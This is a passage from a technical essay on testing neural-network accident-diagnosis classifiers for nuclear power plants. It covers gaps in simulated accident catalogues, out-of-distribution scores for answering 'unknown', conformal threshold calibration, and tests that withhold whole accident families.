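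Some accident behaviour is missing because the simulator's equations cannot produce it. Choi and Lee acknowledge that their simulator, a simplified one-dimensional model, cannot produce all accident phenomena. PCTRAN may share the gap in the 1979 training simulator. Its coolant model puts all the steam in the pressuriser, so steam bubbles in the reactor could not push water up from below. The IAEA handbook includes an exercise modelled on Three Mile Island, but its plots show the pressure, fuel temperatures and hydrogen, not the pressuriser level. A tester can run the exercise and check the level. If it falls with the pressure throughout, no NPPAD-style run from this simulator can represent the symptom that misled the operators.

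Finally, the real plant may differ from the simulated one. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down after 8 seconds and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. In the handbook's exercise, shutdown takes about 40 seconds and the steam generators take about 1,500 seconds to boil dry. They probably last longer mostly because PCTRAN simulates a type of steam generator that holds far more water than those at Three Mile Island did. A classifier trained on the slower sequence would learn the wrong timing for a plant like Three Mile Island.

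A plant may also lack some of the simulator's outputs. PCTRAN can report the flow out of a break, the flow through a ruptured tube and the share of steam in the primary loop because it calculates them, but plants generally have no instrument that measures these directly. A tester should remove every one of NPPAD's 96 channels that has no real sensor behind it. A classifier that relied on the calculated break flow could be nearly perfect in simulation but would not have that input in the plant.

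These gaps overlap. The Three Mile Island accident falls under at least four of them: several failures at once, a leak in an unusual place, operator actions and a misleading indicator. The tester should record every gap an event falls under, because a test that reproduced only Three Mile Island's stuck valve would be easier to classify than the real accident.

### Where to find the missing events

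Event reports are the most direct source for the list. US plant operators send the NRC a licensee event report when something significant goes wrong, and other countries keep similar records. For each report, the tester looks for a catalogue entry with the same cause, location and starting state, a severity within the simulated range, and the same equipment and sensors working. If no entry matches, the tester adds the event to the list, as would have happened with Davis-Besse in 1977, and notes what differed.

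Reading every report is slow, but accident precursor studies have already sorted some of them. A precursor is an event that went part of the way towards core damage. The NRC's first precursor study screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out over 500, roughly 3%. A report qualified if a safety function needed to protect against an accident had failed, if more than one such function had degraded, or if the event began in an unusual way, such as with a total loss of offsite power or a stuck-open primary relief valve.

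The NRC notes that the programme that grew out of this work also covers fires, floods and earthquakes, and draws on reports from inspectors as well as from the plants. For each candidate event, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given what had already failed. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

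That ranking is useful to a tester but can mislead, because it measures how close an event came to damaging the core. If a classifier misidentifies even a minor event, it can lead operators to follow the wrong procedure. Events below the one-in-a-million threshold still belong on the list if their sensor records would differ from the simulated ones.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can supply combinations of failures that have never occurred. It starts from an initial fault, such as a small pipe break, and branches on whether each safety function succeeds or fails, so four functions give 2⁴ = 16 paths. For most of its accidents, NPPAD contains only the path on which every safety function succeeds, because it leaves out failures of mitigation systems, except for one run in which the reactor fails to shut down. The other 15 paths are candidates for the list, and the PRA's frequency estimates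 help the tester decide which to simulate first.

Reports and PRAs contain only what someone has already recorded or modelled. In a hazard analysis, the analyst instead starts from the equipment and works out what would happen if each component opened, closed, started or stopped at the wrong moment. The IAEA handbook lists 24 kinds of component in PCTRAN, which a user can make fail individually through a menu separate from the 20 standard malfunctions. The list includes the pressuriser's relief valve (number 2) and the valves that release steam from the steam generators to the atmosphere (part of number 7). If one of these steam valves stuck open, the event would probably resemble a small steam line break, so a classifier might give the wrong label a high share.

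### Completeness uncertainty

Risk analysts' own models can also leave out contributors to risk, and analysts call the resulting uncertainty "completeness uncertainty." Nobody can prove that a probabilistic risk assessment contains every accident sequence, because that would require a complete list to compare it with.

In its guidance on uncertainty in PRAs, the NRC distinguishes known omissions from unknown ones. Analysts may leave something out because they have no method for modelling it, because they limited the scope (for example, to accidents at power, excluding those during shutdown), or because they expect its contribution to be negligible. They may also disagree about how to represent an effect such as ageing equipment. Under the guidance, analysts can address a known omission by extending the model or by using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item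 would not matter much.

Both remedies also apply to a classifier. To extend the model, the tester would simulate the missing event and add it to the tests. For the pessimistic calculation, the tester would assume that the classifier gives the event the most harmful wrong name, then check whether the plant would stay safe if the operators followed the procedure for the wrongly named accident. If it would, the tester can reasonably give the event lower priority; otherwise, the event needs a test even if it is rare.

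Analysts can't simulate or bound an omission they don't know about. For unknown omissions, the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins, which make a plant more tolerant of surprises. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is an operating procedure that stays safe even when the label is wrong.

About 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010 with more than negligible significance were missing from the NRC's own PRA models. That is a high share, given that specialists maintain these models and that the models contain many more accident sequences than NPPAD has accident types. It is a good reason to distrust any claim that a short catalogue covers almost everything.

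The 30% is not a direct estimate of the earlier formula's $p$, the share of real events outside the accident catalogue. It could be too high, because precursors are a selection of serious events and an event can be missing from a PRA because of a detail that makes little difference to the sensor readings. But the share missing from NPPAD could also be much higher than 30%, because a PRA may well include accidents that NPPAD does not, such as a LOCA with a failed injection pump.

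### A gap table for NPPAD

The table applies the list to NPPAD. The last column gives a test that could represent each gap, at least in part.

| Kind of gap | Does NPPAD cover it? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| New physical cause | No, by definition; examples include a stuck spray valve and fuel failure at power | Keep a whole accident family out of training; simulate component failures that PCTRAN offers |
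| Several failures together | Almost none | Simulate pairs of faults at a few severities, with different delays between them |
| Severity or location outside the range | No; the largest breaks appear to be 100 cm², and there are no leaks from the pressuriser | Simulate breaks up to 2,800 cm²; open the relief valve |
| Different starting state | No; every run starts at full power | Repeat the listed accidents at 75% power, at hot zero power and with fuel of different ages |
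| Operator or safety-system actions | Automatic responses only, apparently | Cut injection or stop the coolant pumps partway through a run |
| Faulty sensors | No | Freeze, shift or slowly drift channels in existing runs |
| Behaviour beyond the equations | No | Use a more detailed simulator, measurements from test facilities or records of real events |
| Plant that differs from the model | No; all runs represent one three-loop plant | Use a simulator of another plant or records from the plant itself |
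| Anything nobody has thought of | No | None |

The sensor row is the easiest to test, because the tester only edits existing files. The faults added to those files should match how instruments fail. For example, a level channel that sticks at its last value produces a flat line, which adding random noise to every channel would not reproduce. Combinations, new severities, starting states and operator actions need new simulations, but PCTRAN can supply many of them. A tester who has only the downloaded dataset cannot fill those rows and should mark them as untested.

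More runs of PCTRAN cannot fill the rows for missing behaviour and plant differences. Another simulator helps only where its equations or plant data are better, and it may share simplifications with the first, so the two could agree on a pressure curve and both be wrong. Recorded events don't contain these simplifications, but they are few and cover only what has already happened.

No simulation can fill the last row, because somebody has to specify an event before a simulator can run it. Even when an accident family is withheld from the classifier, the developer knew enough about it to simulate it. At Three Mile Island, valves in the emergency feedwater lines were closed for reasons investigators never established. The closed valves would have been easy to specify, but it was hard to anticipate them together with a relief valve that stuck open and a light that suggested it had closed.

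## Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

A classifier cannot identify an accident that is missing from its catalogue, but it can output "unknown" instead of an accident name. This output is called a rejection. The developer adds a score that measures how unusual the sensor record is and sets a threshold, and the program rejects any record that scores above it.

Rejection can go wrong in two ways. In a false rejection, the classifier answers "unknown" to an accident of a type that was in its training data. In a missed unknown, it gives a known accident name to an event of a type that was absent from training. Lowering the threshold increases false rejections and reduces missed unknowns, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better score.

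### "Don't know" in the 1990s

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a diagnostic program should label a transient "don't-know" if the training data contain nothing similar. They pointed out that the most popular network of the time, the multilayer perceptron, has no measure of how close a new record is to the training set. It learns boundaries between classes, and those boundaries extend into regions where it had no training data.

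They used a probabilistic neural network instead, which keeps its training examples and compares new data with them. In its standard form it computes, for each class $c$,

$$p_c(x)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the new sample, the $x_i$ are the $N_c$ training samples of that class, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. Far from every training sample, all the terms are close to zero, so every class gets a low value and the program can answer "don't know". Softmax loses this information because it divides by the total. Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the network on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a three-loop pressurised water reactor. They also noted that the closest training examples can serve as an explanation, since an operator can see which simulated accidents the event resembles.

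*Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety* (Attieh, Gribok and colleagues, probably late 1990s) describes a different design. It uses eight networks, each trained to output 1 for its own accident and 0 for everything else. If no output comes close to 1, the answer is "don't know". The data were 48 runs from the Watts Bar plant's training simulator, covering eight accidents at three severities and two power levels. The networks could not tell hot-leg from cold-leg LOCAs, because the 350 recorded signals were nearly the same for both, so the researchers merged the two.

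They had not yet tested the system on unseen runs, so there is no evidence that the "don't know" answer works. It may not work, because the LOCA network is trained to output 0 for the seven other accidents, but its training doesn't determine the output for a ninth. Without a proximity measure like the one Bartal and colleagues asked for, that output could be close to 1.

Other groups checked the diagnosis with a second program. Attieh and colleagues describe a 1993 system by Ohga and Seki that compared the network's answer with actual valve positions and pump status. If these didn't match the answer, the system told operators not to rely on it. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using artificial neural networks*, an Iowa State University conference paper from the early 1990s, describes a second model that predicts the error of the first, using 10 scenarios from the San Onofre simulator.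 Such a model is trained on errors from listed accidents, so its estimate for an unlisted one is an extrapolation. Embrechts and Benedek returned to the "don't know" answer in 2004.

Recent work has mostly changed the scores. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), which introduces a rejection method called SCOPE, lists several nuclear studies whose methods can reject unknown accidents. Its main criticism is that these studies set their thresholds by rules of thumb, so nobody can say how often the methods would reject an accident they should recognise.

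### Five scores for how unusual an event is

In all five scores below, a higher value means a more unusual event.

The simplest score uses the highest class probability:

$$s(x)=1-\max_i S(z)_i$$

This score is one minus the top softmax share, so it takes almost no extra computation. It typically fails as in the earlier softmax example, where a LOCA and an unlisted event both got a top share of 0.84. Both score 0.16, so no threshold can separate them.

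This score can also cause false rejections. NPPAD has separate classes for hot-leg and cold-leg LOCAs. If a classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, the event scores 0.5 and may be above the threshold, even though the two LOCA classes together have all of the probability. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe the same problem in image datasets with many similar classes. They cite results in which the highest raw score, before softmax, worked better on such data. The highest raw score would also separate the two events in the softmax example, although an unlisted event's raw scores are not always that low.

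The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample is from the average of the training data, taking into account which channels normally move together:

$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which contains each channel's variance and how each pair of channels varies together. Suppose that pressuriser pressure and level have a correlation of 0.9 in the training runs. $D^2$ is 4.2 if both are two standard deviations below average, but 80 if the pressure is two below and the level two above. A check on each channel separately would rate the two cases as equally unusual. The operators at Three Mile Island saw the pressure fall while the level rose. With several accident classes, the developer computes the distance to each class and uses the smallest.

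The distance models each class as an ellipsoid, which fits many transients poorly. NPPAD's pipe breaks start from the same full-power state and follow curved paths that depend on the size of the break. An ellipsoid large enough to hold all these paths also contains much empty space between them, and an unlisted accident could pass through that space with a low score.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the ellipsoid by comparing the event with individual training examples. SCOPE first passes a window of 30 samples (five minutes) through an encoder, a network that summarises the window as a list of 32 numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. Training pulls windows from the same accident family together and pushes different families apart. The score is

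$$s(x)=\frac{1-e^{\top}e_{(k)}}{2}$$

where $e$ is the vector for the new window and $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar training vector, with $k=5$ in SCOPE. The score is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

The encoder is the weak point because its training doesn't require it to keep information that doesn't help separate the listed families. SCOPE's encoder was trained on LOCAs, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks. It may discard the slow changes that a moderator dilution causes, because they aren't needed to separate those four families. The dilution's vectors would then lie close to one of the known families, even though the raw sensor record looks different.

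An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. With $E$ for the compression and $R$ for the rebuilding, the score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-R(E(x))\rVert^2$$

A network trained only on known accidents sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar ones well, although the method relies on it rebuilding them badly. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear version of the method, shows why. It keeps only the few directions in which the training data vary most. If an event moves the readings along one of those directions, the error is zero no matter how far they move. An accident ten times as severe as any in training could therefore score as ordinary if the readings changed in familiar proportions.

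OpenMax adds "unknown" as an extra class before softmax. For each class $i$, it measures the distance $d_i$ between the network's internal activations for the new event and their average over the training examples of that class. It then compares $d_i$ with the largest distances among those examples, using a curve from extreme value statistics:

$$F_i(d)=1-e^{-(d/\lambda_i)^{\kappa_i}}$$

The constants $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_i$ come from fitting the curve to the training distances. $F_i$ is near 0 for a typical member of the class and near 1 for an event farther out than almost any training example. OpenMax uses it to move part of each class's raw score $z_i$ to the unknown class, which has index 0:

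$$\hat z_i=z_i\,(1-r_iF_i(d_i)),\qquad \hat z_0=\sum_i z_i\,r_iF_i(d_i)$$

The weight $r_i$ is 1 for the top-scoring class and smaller for the others. For example, if the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the event is far from all three classes, with $F_i=0.9$ for each, then the unknown class gets a score of 5.1 and the other three each get less than 1. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 97%.

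OpenMax can fail when the raw scores are negative. The unlisted event in the earlier example had scores of −3, −5 and −6. With the same weights and distances, the unknown class gets −7.5 and LOCA gets −0.3, so the answer is "LOCA" with a share of 83%. Adding 7 to every raw score doesn't change the output of ordinary softmax, but it changes the OpenMax answer from "LOCA" to "unknown". A tester should check the signs of the raw scores on unusual inputs before trusting an OpenMax result.

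All five scores work poorly on near unknowns, which are events left out of training whose sensor records closely resemble those of a trained accident. A steam valve that sticks open may look so much like a small steam line break that it gets a score typical of a trained accident.

The best score also depends on the network that produces the features. In Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's image experiments, distance-like scores did best on new kinds of image with a convolutional network trained from scratch, but other scores were more reliable with a fine-tuned transformer. Scores based on class probabilities were best at a different task, catching mistakes among the known classes. Image results may not carry over to sensor records, but they are a good reason to compare the scores again whenever the developer changes the network.

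### Setting the threshold

Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold from a chosen limit on false rejections. The developer sets aside $m$ runs of listed accidents that played no part in training, computes one score for each run and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the limit on false rejections is $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

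To see why this works, add one future run of a listed accident to the $m$ calibration runs. If the future run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ ranks. The classifier rejects it only if its rank is above $k$, so the probability of a false rejection is

$$\frac{m+1-k}{m+1}\le\alpha$$

SCOPE has 142 calibration runs. For a limit of 5%, the rank is ⌈143 × 0.95⌉ = 136, and the probability of a false rejection is 7/143, or 4.9%. Ties between scores can only lower this probability.

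The rank cannot exceed $m$, because there are only $m$ scores to choose from. This requires $(m+1)(1-\alpha)\le m$, which rearranges to

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1$$

A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the classifier never answers "unknown". SCOPE has this problem at its strictest setting. Its developer divides the limit by a safety margin in case the calibration runs are too much alike. A margin of 2.22 turns a limit of 1% into 0.45%, which needs about 222 runs, but only 142 are available. The paper also reports an average margin of 1.52, which would still need 151 runs. If a report says that no known accident was rejected, the reason may be that the threshold was infinite.

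The guarantee limits only false rejections. It doesn't limit how many unknown events the classifier misses, because its derivation doesn't involve unknown events. A program that ignored the sensors and gave every run a random score would satisfy the same guarantee. At a limit of 5%, it would reject about 5% of known accidents and miss about 95% of unknown ones.

Even for known accidents, the guarantee holds only on average. With four equally common accident families, a false rejection rate of 5% could mean rejecting 20% of tube ruptures and none of the rest. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each family, which requires 19 runs per family. NPPAD has about a hundred feedwater line breaks, so setting aside a fifth of them would be just enough.

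The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, the minimum needed to set a threshold for a 5% limit, about one calibration set in 20 produces a threshold whose actual false rejection rate is above 14%. With 142 runs, the corresponding figure is about 8%.

The assumption that future runs resemble the calibration runs is a bigger concern. If the developer splits NPPAD's runs at random, most calibration runs will have a near-copy in the training data. Their nearest-neighbour distances will be very small, and so will the threshold. The distance for a real pipe break at 90% power, recorded by noisy sensors, could then exceed the threshold, and the classifier might answer "unknown" to most real LOCAs. A tester can check for this by simulating listed accidents at other power levels, adding realistic sensor noise and counting the rejections.

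*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* acknowledges that sensor drift, ageing equipment and operator actions can break the assumption. It recommends recalibrating regularly on recent known runs that represent the plant. Since a plant has almost no accident records of its own, this would in practice mean updating the simulator and rerunning it.

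### Why calibration uses runs rather than windows

An NPPAD run of 400 samples contains 371 windows of 30 samples, so 142 runs provide more than 50,000 windows. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 samples, so they are not independent, and the argument about equally likely ranks does not apply to them. Calibrating on these windows therefore does not justify a very strict limit, despite their number.

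Calibrating on windows also controls the wrong error. An operator cares whether the classifier rejects a known accident at any point, and every window is another opportunity to do so. If the false rejection rate were 1% per window and the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in a run would be

$$1-0.99^{371}\approx 0.976$$

Real windows are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

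SCOPE deals with both problems by giving each run the highest score among its windows. A run then exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one of its windows does, and the calibration set contains one number per run. The guarantee holds however the windows within a run depend on each other.

This ties the threshold to the length of the runs. NPPAD's runs last a little over an hour on average, less than half as long as the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open. A longer record has more windows, and therefore more chances of a high score, so the false rejection rate could exceed the limit. The tester should either calibrate on runs as long as those expected in use or specify how long after the start of an accident the classifier may run.

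### Detecting an abnormality and recognising an unlisted accident

Many studies describe their method as "anomaly detection", which can mean either noticing that the plant is no longer operating normally or recognizing that an accident under way is not on the classifier's list.

| | Normal operation | Listed accident | Unlisted accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality detector, trained on normal operation | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
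| Classifier with rejection, trained on listed accidents | Not its task | Accident name | "Unknown" |

An abnormality detector should respond the same way to a LOCA as to an event nobody has modelled, so its alarm does not help operators decide whether to trust a classifier's diagnosis of a LOCA. By the time they need a diagnosis, the reactor has usually shut down and they already know that something is wrong. SCOPE's developer intends it to start only after an alarm or a reactor trip.

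### The chi-squared detector on NPPAD

Ohemeng and Sheldon trained an abnormality detector on NPPAD's normal record. Its score, which they call chi-squared, is the Mahalanobis distance from normal operation over 96 channels, and its threshold is the 99th percentile of that distance in the 200 training samples. They scored 102 normal samples held out at random and 110,369 accident samples from 245 files.

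They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the rejection tests, it compares unknown runs with known ones. The table compares the chi-squared detector with three others: the largest deviation in any single channel, PCA reconstruction error, and isolation forest, which scores samples by how easily random splits separate them from the rest.

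| Detector | AUROC | Accident samples flagged | Normal samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.9989 | 96.61% | 0.98% |
| Largest single-channel deviation | 0.9932 | 89.53% | 0.98% |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.9903 | 89.57% | 4.90% |
| Isolation forest | 0.9762 | 81.79% | 2.94% |

The chi-squared detector flagged every sample for 14 of the 17 accident types. It flagged 97.1% of samples for turbine trip, 92.5% for rod insertion and only 70.6% for load rejection. Ohemeng and Sheldon explain that the plant's control system partly compensates for these three disturbances, which keeps the readings near their normal range for a while.

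They also report that the detector found all 17 accident types, but this means little, because a single flagged sample counted as a detection. The files contain about 450 samples on average. If the samples were independent, a file of that length with no accident would have about a 99% chance of at least one alarm at a false alarm rate of 1%.

More seriously, the detector may be responding to some difference in starting values between the normal file and the accident files. In most accident types the first sample in the file already exceeds the threshold, so the median detection time is 0 seconds. Ohemeng and Sheldon attribute this to the files beginning at the fault. But pressures and temperatures have barely changed at the moment a pipe breaks, and if Qi and colleagues are right about the start time, the plant is still healthy. A tester can check for a difference in starting values by comparing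 the first row of each accident file with the normal record. If they differ, part of the 96.61% is unrelated to accidents.

The study credits the detector's success to the way it uses correlations between channels, but one of its own checks casts doubt on this. With 96 channels, the covariance matrix has 4,656 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 200 samples. Ohemeng and Sheldon therefore used shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $C$ with a simple matrix that has no correlations:

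$$\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,C+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{96}\,I$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the channel variances, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the automatically chosen $\lambda$ was about 0.15. When Ohemeng and Sheldon varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the AUROC changed by less than 0.001. At $\lambda=1$ the correlations are gone, and the score is just the ordinary distance from the average. NPPAD's accident samples are apparently so far from the normal record that almost any distance measure detects them. Ohemeng and Sheldon also treat all 96 channels as standard plant measurements, but the break flow is calculated, not a standard measurement.

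Small sensor errors gave a very different result. Ohemeng and Sheldon added a slowly wandering error to the 10 most variable channels of the normal test samples, to imitate an attacker who falsifies readings. When the error stayed within half a standard deviation, the chi-squared detector flagged 1.5% of the samples, barely more than the 0.98% it flagged without any error. It flagged 5.6% at one standard deviation, 64.3% at two and 93.2% at five. PCA had been worse on accidents but did much better on small errors, flagging 36.9% of the samples at half a standard deviation and 87.2% at one.

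Shrinkage may explain part of this weakness. It adds the same amount of variance in every direction, and because Ohemeng and Sheldon did not rescale the channels, that amount depends mostly on the channels with the largest numerical values. Small departures from the usual correlations then add little to the distance. The study's threshold of 20 is consistent with this, since the 99th percentile of $D^2$ would be about 131 for 96 normally distributed channels with a known covariance. Channels that hardly move in normal operation may also account for some of the gap. Repeating the drift test with rescaled channels would show how much of the insensitivity comes from not rescaling them.

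An AUROC of 0.9989 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise unlisted accidents. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a Mahalanobis score of 0.820 for separating unlisted accident families from listed ones in SCOPE's tests.

### Distance checks on nuclear forecasts

Researchers have also used distance to decide when to trust a forecast. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* describes a network that imitates MAAP, a much slower simulation code, to forecast 72 hours of a severe accident rather than classify it. The network uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors can build up.

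The researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance from the training data at every step of a forecast and averaged it. They set the threshold at the 40th percentile of this average over 550 calibration scenarios. They accepted forecasts below the threshold and sent the rest to MAAP. This screen accepted an average of 36.8% of 550 other scenarios over four training runs of the network, and none of the accepted forecasts failed. In the main training run, 18 of the 550 forecasts failed and the screen accepted 202. If it had accepted 202 at random, the chance of avoiding all 18 failures would have been less than one in a thousand, so the distance does help identify forecasts that are likely to fail.

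However, a forecast counted as "failed" only if its total squared error was larger than that of a flat line at each variable's average. By a more practical standard, 8.8% of the accepted forecasts were wrong about the temperature at the core exit. They missed its peak by more than 100 °C, were more than an hour off on when it passed about 1,200 °C, or disagreed with MAAP on whether it got that hot. The distance predicted these errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.579. The researchers also chose the 40% level after comparing several options on the same scenarios, so they recommend confirming it on new ones.

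All the scenarios belong to one accident family (a total loss of component cooling water), one reactor design and one simulation code, so the study did not test the screen on any unlisted accident. Its threshold would also be unusable in a control room, because it rejects more than 60% of scenarios from the training family. That rate is acceptable when rejected scenarios go to a slower calculation, but operators who saw "unknown" for 60% of ordinary LOCAs would soon ignore the screen.

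Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, use disagreement between networks in place of distance. Their networks estimate reactor conditions that no sensor measures directly. One of their methods trains $M$ copies of a network from different random starting weights, where 10 copies may be enough, and computes how much their estimates $\mu_m(x)$ vary:

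$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x)^2-\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x)\right)^2$$

Where training data are plentiful, the copies give similar outputs because they have all learned the same thing. Elsewhere their outputs can differ, so high variance is treated as a sign that the training data do not cover the input. In the case studies, this could identify unseen data if the method and threshold were suitable. It fails when the copies give the same wrong answer, which can happen because they share training data and a design.

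Wang and colleagues also describe earlier work by Gurgen and Dinh, who compared whole records using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time to align two records before measuring the distance between them. The networks' errors grew with the distance to the closest training record. A familiar accident that develops more slowly in the real plant would not look unusual just because of its speed, but the method would also miss an event that differs from the training records only in speed.

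Wang and colleagues choose their threshold by checking how well it separates covered from uncovered examples, whereas conformal calibration uses only known runs. Uncovered examples can improve the threshold, but it may then suit only the kinds of novelty in those examples. If a developer tunes the threshold on load rejections, the classifier's success at labelling them "unknown" is no longer evidence that it can recognise an event it has never encountered.

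## Withholding whole accident families from training

A calibrated threshold does not limit how many unknown events a classifier misses, so testers have to measure this on events that were not used to build it. Because there are too few recorded accidents for this, developers instead simulate an accident family, keep it out of training, calibration and model selection, and then check whether the finished classifier labels it "unknown".

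### The procedure

1. Group the accidents in the catalogue into families by physical cause, and write the grouping down.
2. Choose one family and set all its runs aside. Divide the other families' runs into training, validation, calibration and test sets, keeping each run whole.
3. Train the classifier and choose its configuration using only the training and validation runs.
4. Fix the score that measures how unusual a record is, and compute the threshold from the calibration runs.
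5. Test the classifier once, on the withheld family and on the test runs of the trained families.
6. Return the family to the catalogue, withhold the next one and start again with an untrained network.
7. Report the result for each family separately.

Information about the withheld family can reach the classifier by routes other than the training set. Suppose the withheld family is rod withdrawal, which raises the reactor's power. Rescaling the power channel with limits taken from all runs hides how far its readings lie outside the training range. If the calibration set contains rod withdrawals, their unusual scores push the threshold up, and later rod withdrawals score below it. If the developer picks the window length that catches the most rod withdrawals, the result applies to a classifier tuned to catch them.

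Repeating the procedure for every family takes time. NPPAD's twelve graded accident types form nine families once the tester merges those that differ only in location. The tester must then train 45 networks, five per family, each from different random starting weights. Six NPPAD conditions have only one run each, which is too few to estimate a detection rate because the result can only be 0% or 100%.

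Reporting results separately for each family reveals failures that an average can hide. A classifier that rejects every run from four families and none from a fifth has an average detection rate of 80%, the same as one that rejects 80% of the runs from each family. But the first gives operators no protection against the fifth type of accident.

### Which accidents to withhold together

Suppose a tester trains a classifier on NPPAD's cold-leg LOCAs and withholds the hot-leg ones. Attieh and colleagues found that the two produce nearly the same signals, so the classifier will probably label the hot-leg LOCAs "LOCA, cold leg". The tester has to count this as a missed unknown, even though the LOCA procedure would be the right one to follow. If the classifier labels them "unknown" instead, the tester counts a success, but a classifier that rejects a LOCA because of where the pipe broke will probably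 reject many real LOCAs too. Neither result helps predict how the classifier would handle a new kind of accident.

Ahmad Aseeri, the developer of SCOPE, avoids this by merging such pairs before the split. Hot-leg and cold-leg breaks become one LOCA family, and ruptures in steam generators A and B become one tube rupture family. He merges them because emergency procedures depend on the mechanism of the fault, not its exact location.

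Other groupings are less obvious. A letdown line break drains primary water, as a LOCA does, but spills it outside the containment. Rod withdrawal and rod insertion involve the same equipment but have opposite effects. One workable rule is to put two accidents in different families if operators would need different procedures for them. The tester should write the rule down before the test, because regrouping afterwards can make wrong diagnoses count as correct. For example, if a classifier labels letdown line breaks "LOCA", someone could then move them into the LOCA family.

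### Openness

Openness measures how many of the tested classes are new to the classifier:

$$O=1-\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K+T}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of trained classes and $T$ is the total number of classes in the test, both trained and untrained. Openness is 0 when the test contains only trained classes ($T=K$) and approaches 1 as the number of untrained classes grows.

SCOPE has 4 trained families and 11 untrained categories, so $K=4$, $T=15$ and

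$$O=1-\sqrt{\frac{8}{19}}\approx 0.35$$

The openness depends on how the tester counts classes. Only five of the 11 untrained categories have more than one run, and counting just those gives $T=9$ and an openness of 0.22. If the tester did not merge the near-identical classes, the same runs would form 7 trained classes out of 18, with an openness of 0.25.

Openness also doesn't reflect which classes are withheld. Withholding only moderator dilution and training on NPPAD's other eight graded families gives an openness of 0.03, but it could be a harder test than SCOPE's because the trained families would include rod withdrawal, which, like dilution, raises the reactor's power without a leak. None of SCOPE's four trained families begins by disturbing the chain reaction directly. Openness is mostly useful for noticing that two studies are not comparable, so a test report should name the trained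 and withheld families.

### Early tests on a Korean simulator

In *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained on 40 loss-of-coolant accidents and 12 tube ruptures and left out steam line breaks. Their data came from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's compact nuclear simulator, which Choi and Lee also used. A recurrent network classified each accident, but the algorithm replaced its label with "untrained event" if an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded the largest error during training.

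Yang and Kim tested two runs. The error for a 40 cm² LOCA stayed below the threshold. For a 900 cm² steam line break, it exceeded the threshold only late in the run, and the diagnosis kept changing. These results show that the method can work, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it fails. The threshold was the largest training error, which may be too low and cause false rejections because a network usually reconstructs its training data better than new data. If Yang and Kim had set aside 52 comparable runs for calibration and used the largest error among them as the threshold, the probability of falsely rejecting another such run would have been at most 1/53, or 1.9%.

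A later article, *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* (2020), applied the same two kinds of network to accidents that begin while the plant is raising its power. This matters because a classifier may otherwise mistake an unfamiliar starting state for an unfamiliar accident.

Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Detection of Untrained Class for Accident Diagnosis Model*, withheld LOCAs, tube ruptures and steam line breaks in turn, using data from the same simulator. Each time, they trained on the other two accidents and tested OpenMax on the withheld one. OpenMax detected more than 99% of the withheld windows in all three cases, and accuracy on the trained accidents fell by at most 1.34 percentage points.

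Five months later they repeated the test with three activation functions, the formulas that determine each network node's output. The results are in Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*:

| Withheld accident | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line break | 99.06% | 89.38% | 37.77% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
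| LOCA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Before Kim and colleagues added OpenMax, all nine networks classified the trained accidents with 100% accuracy, so ordinary accuracy could not be used to predict that one of them would miss 62% of the steam line breaks. Kim and colleagues could not explain the difference and left it to further work.

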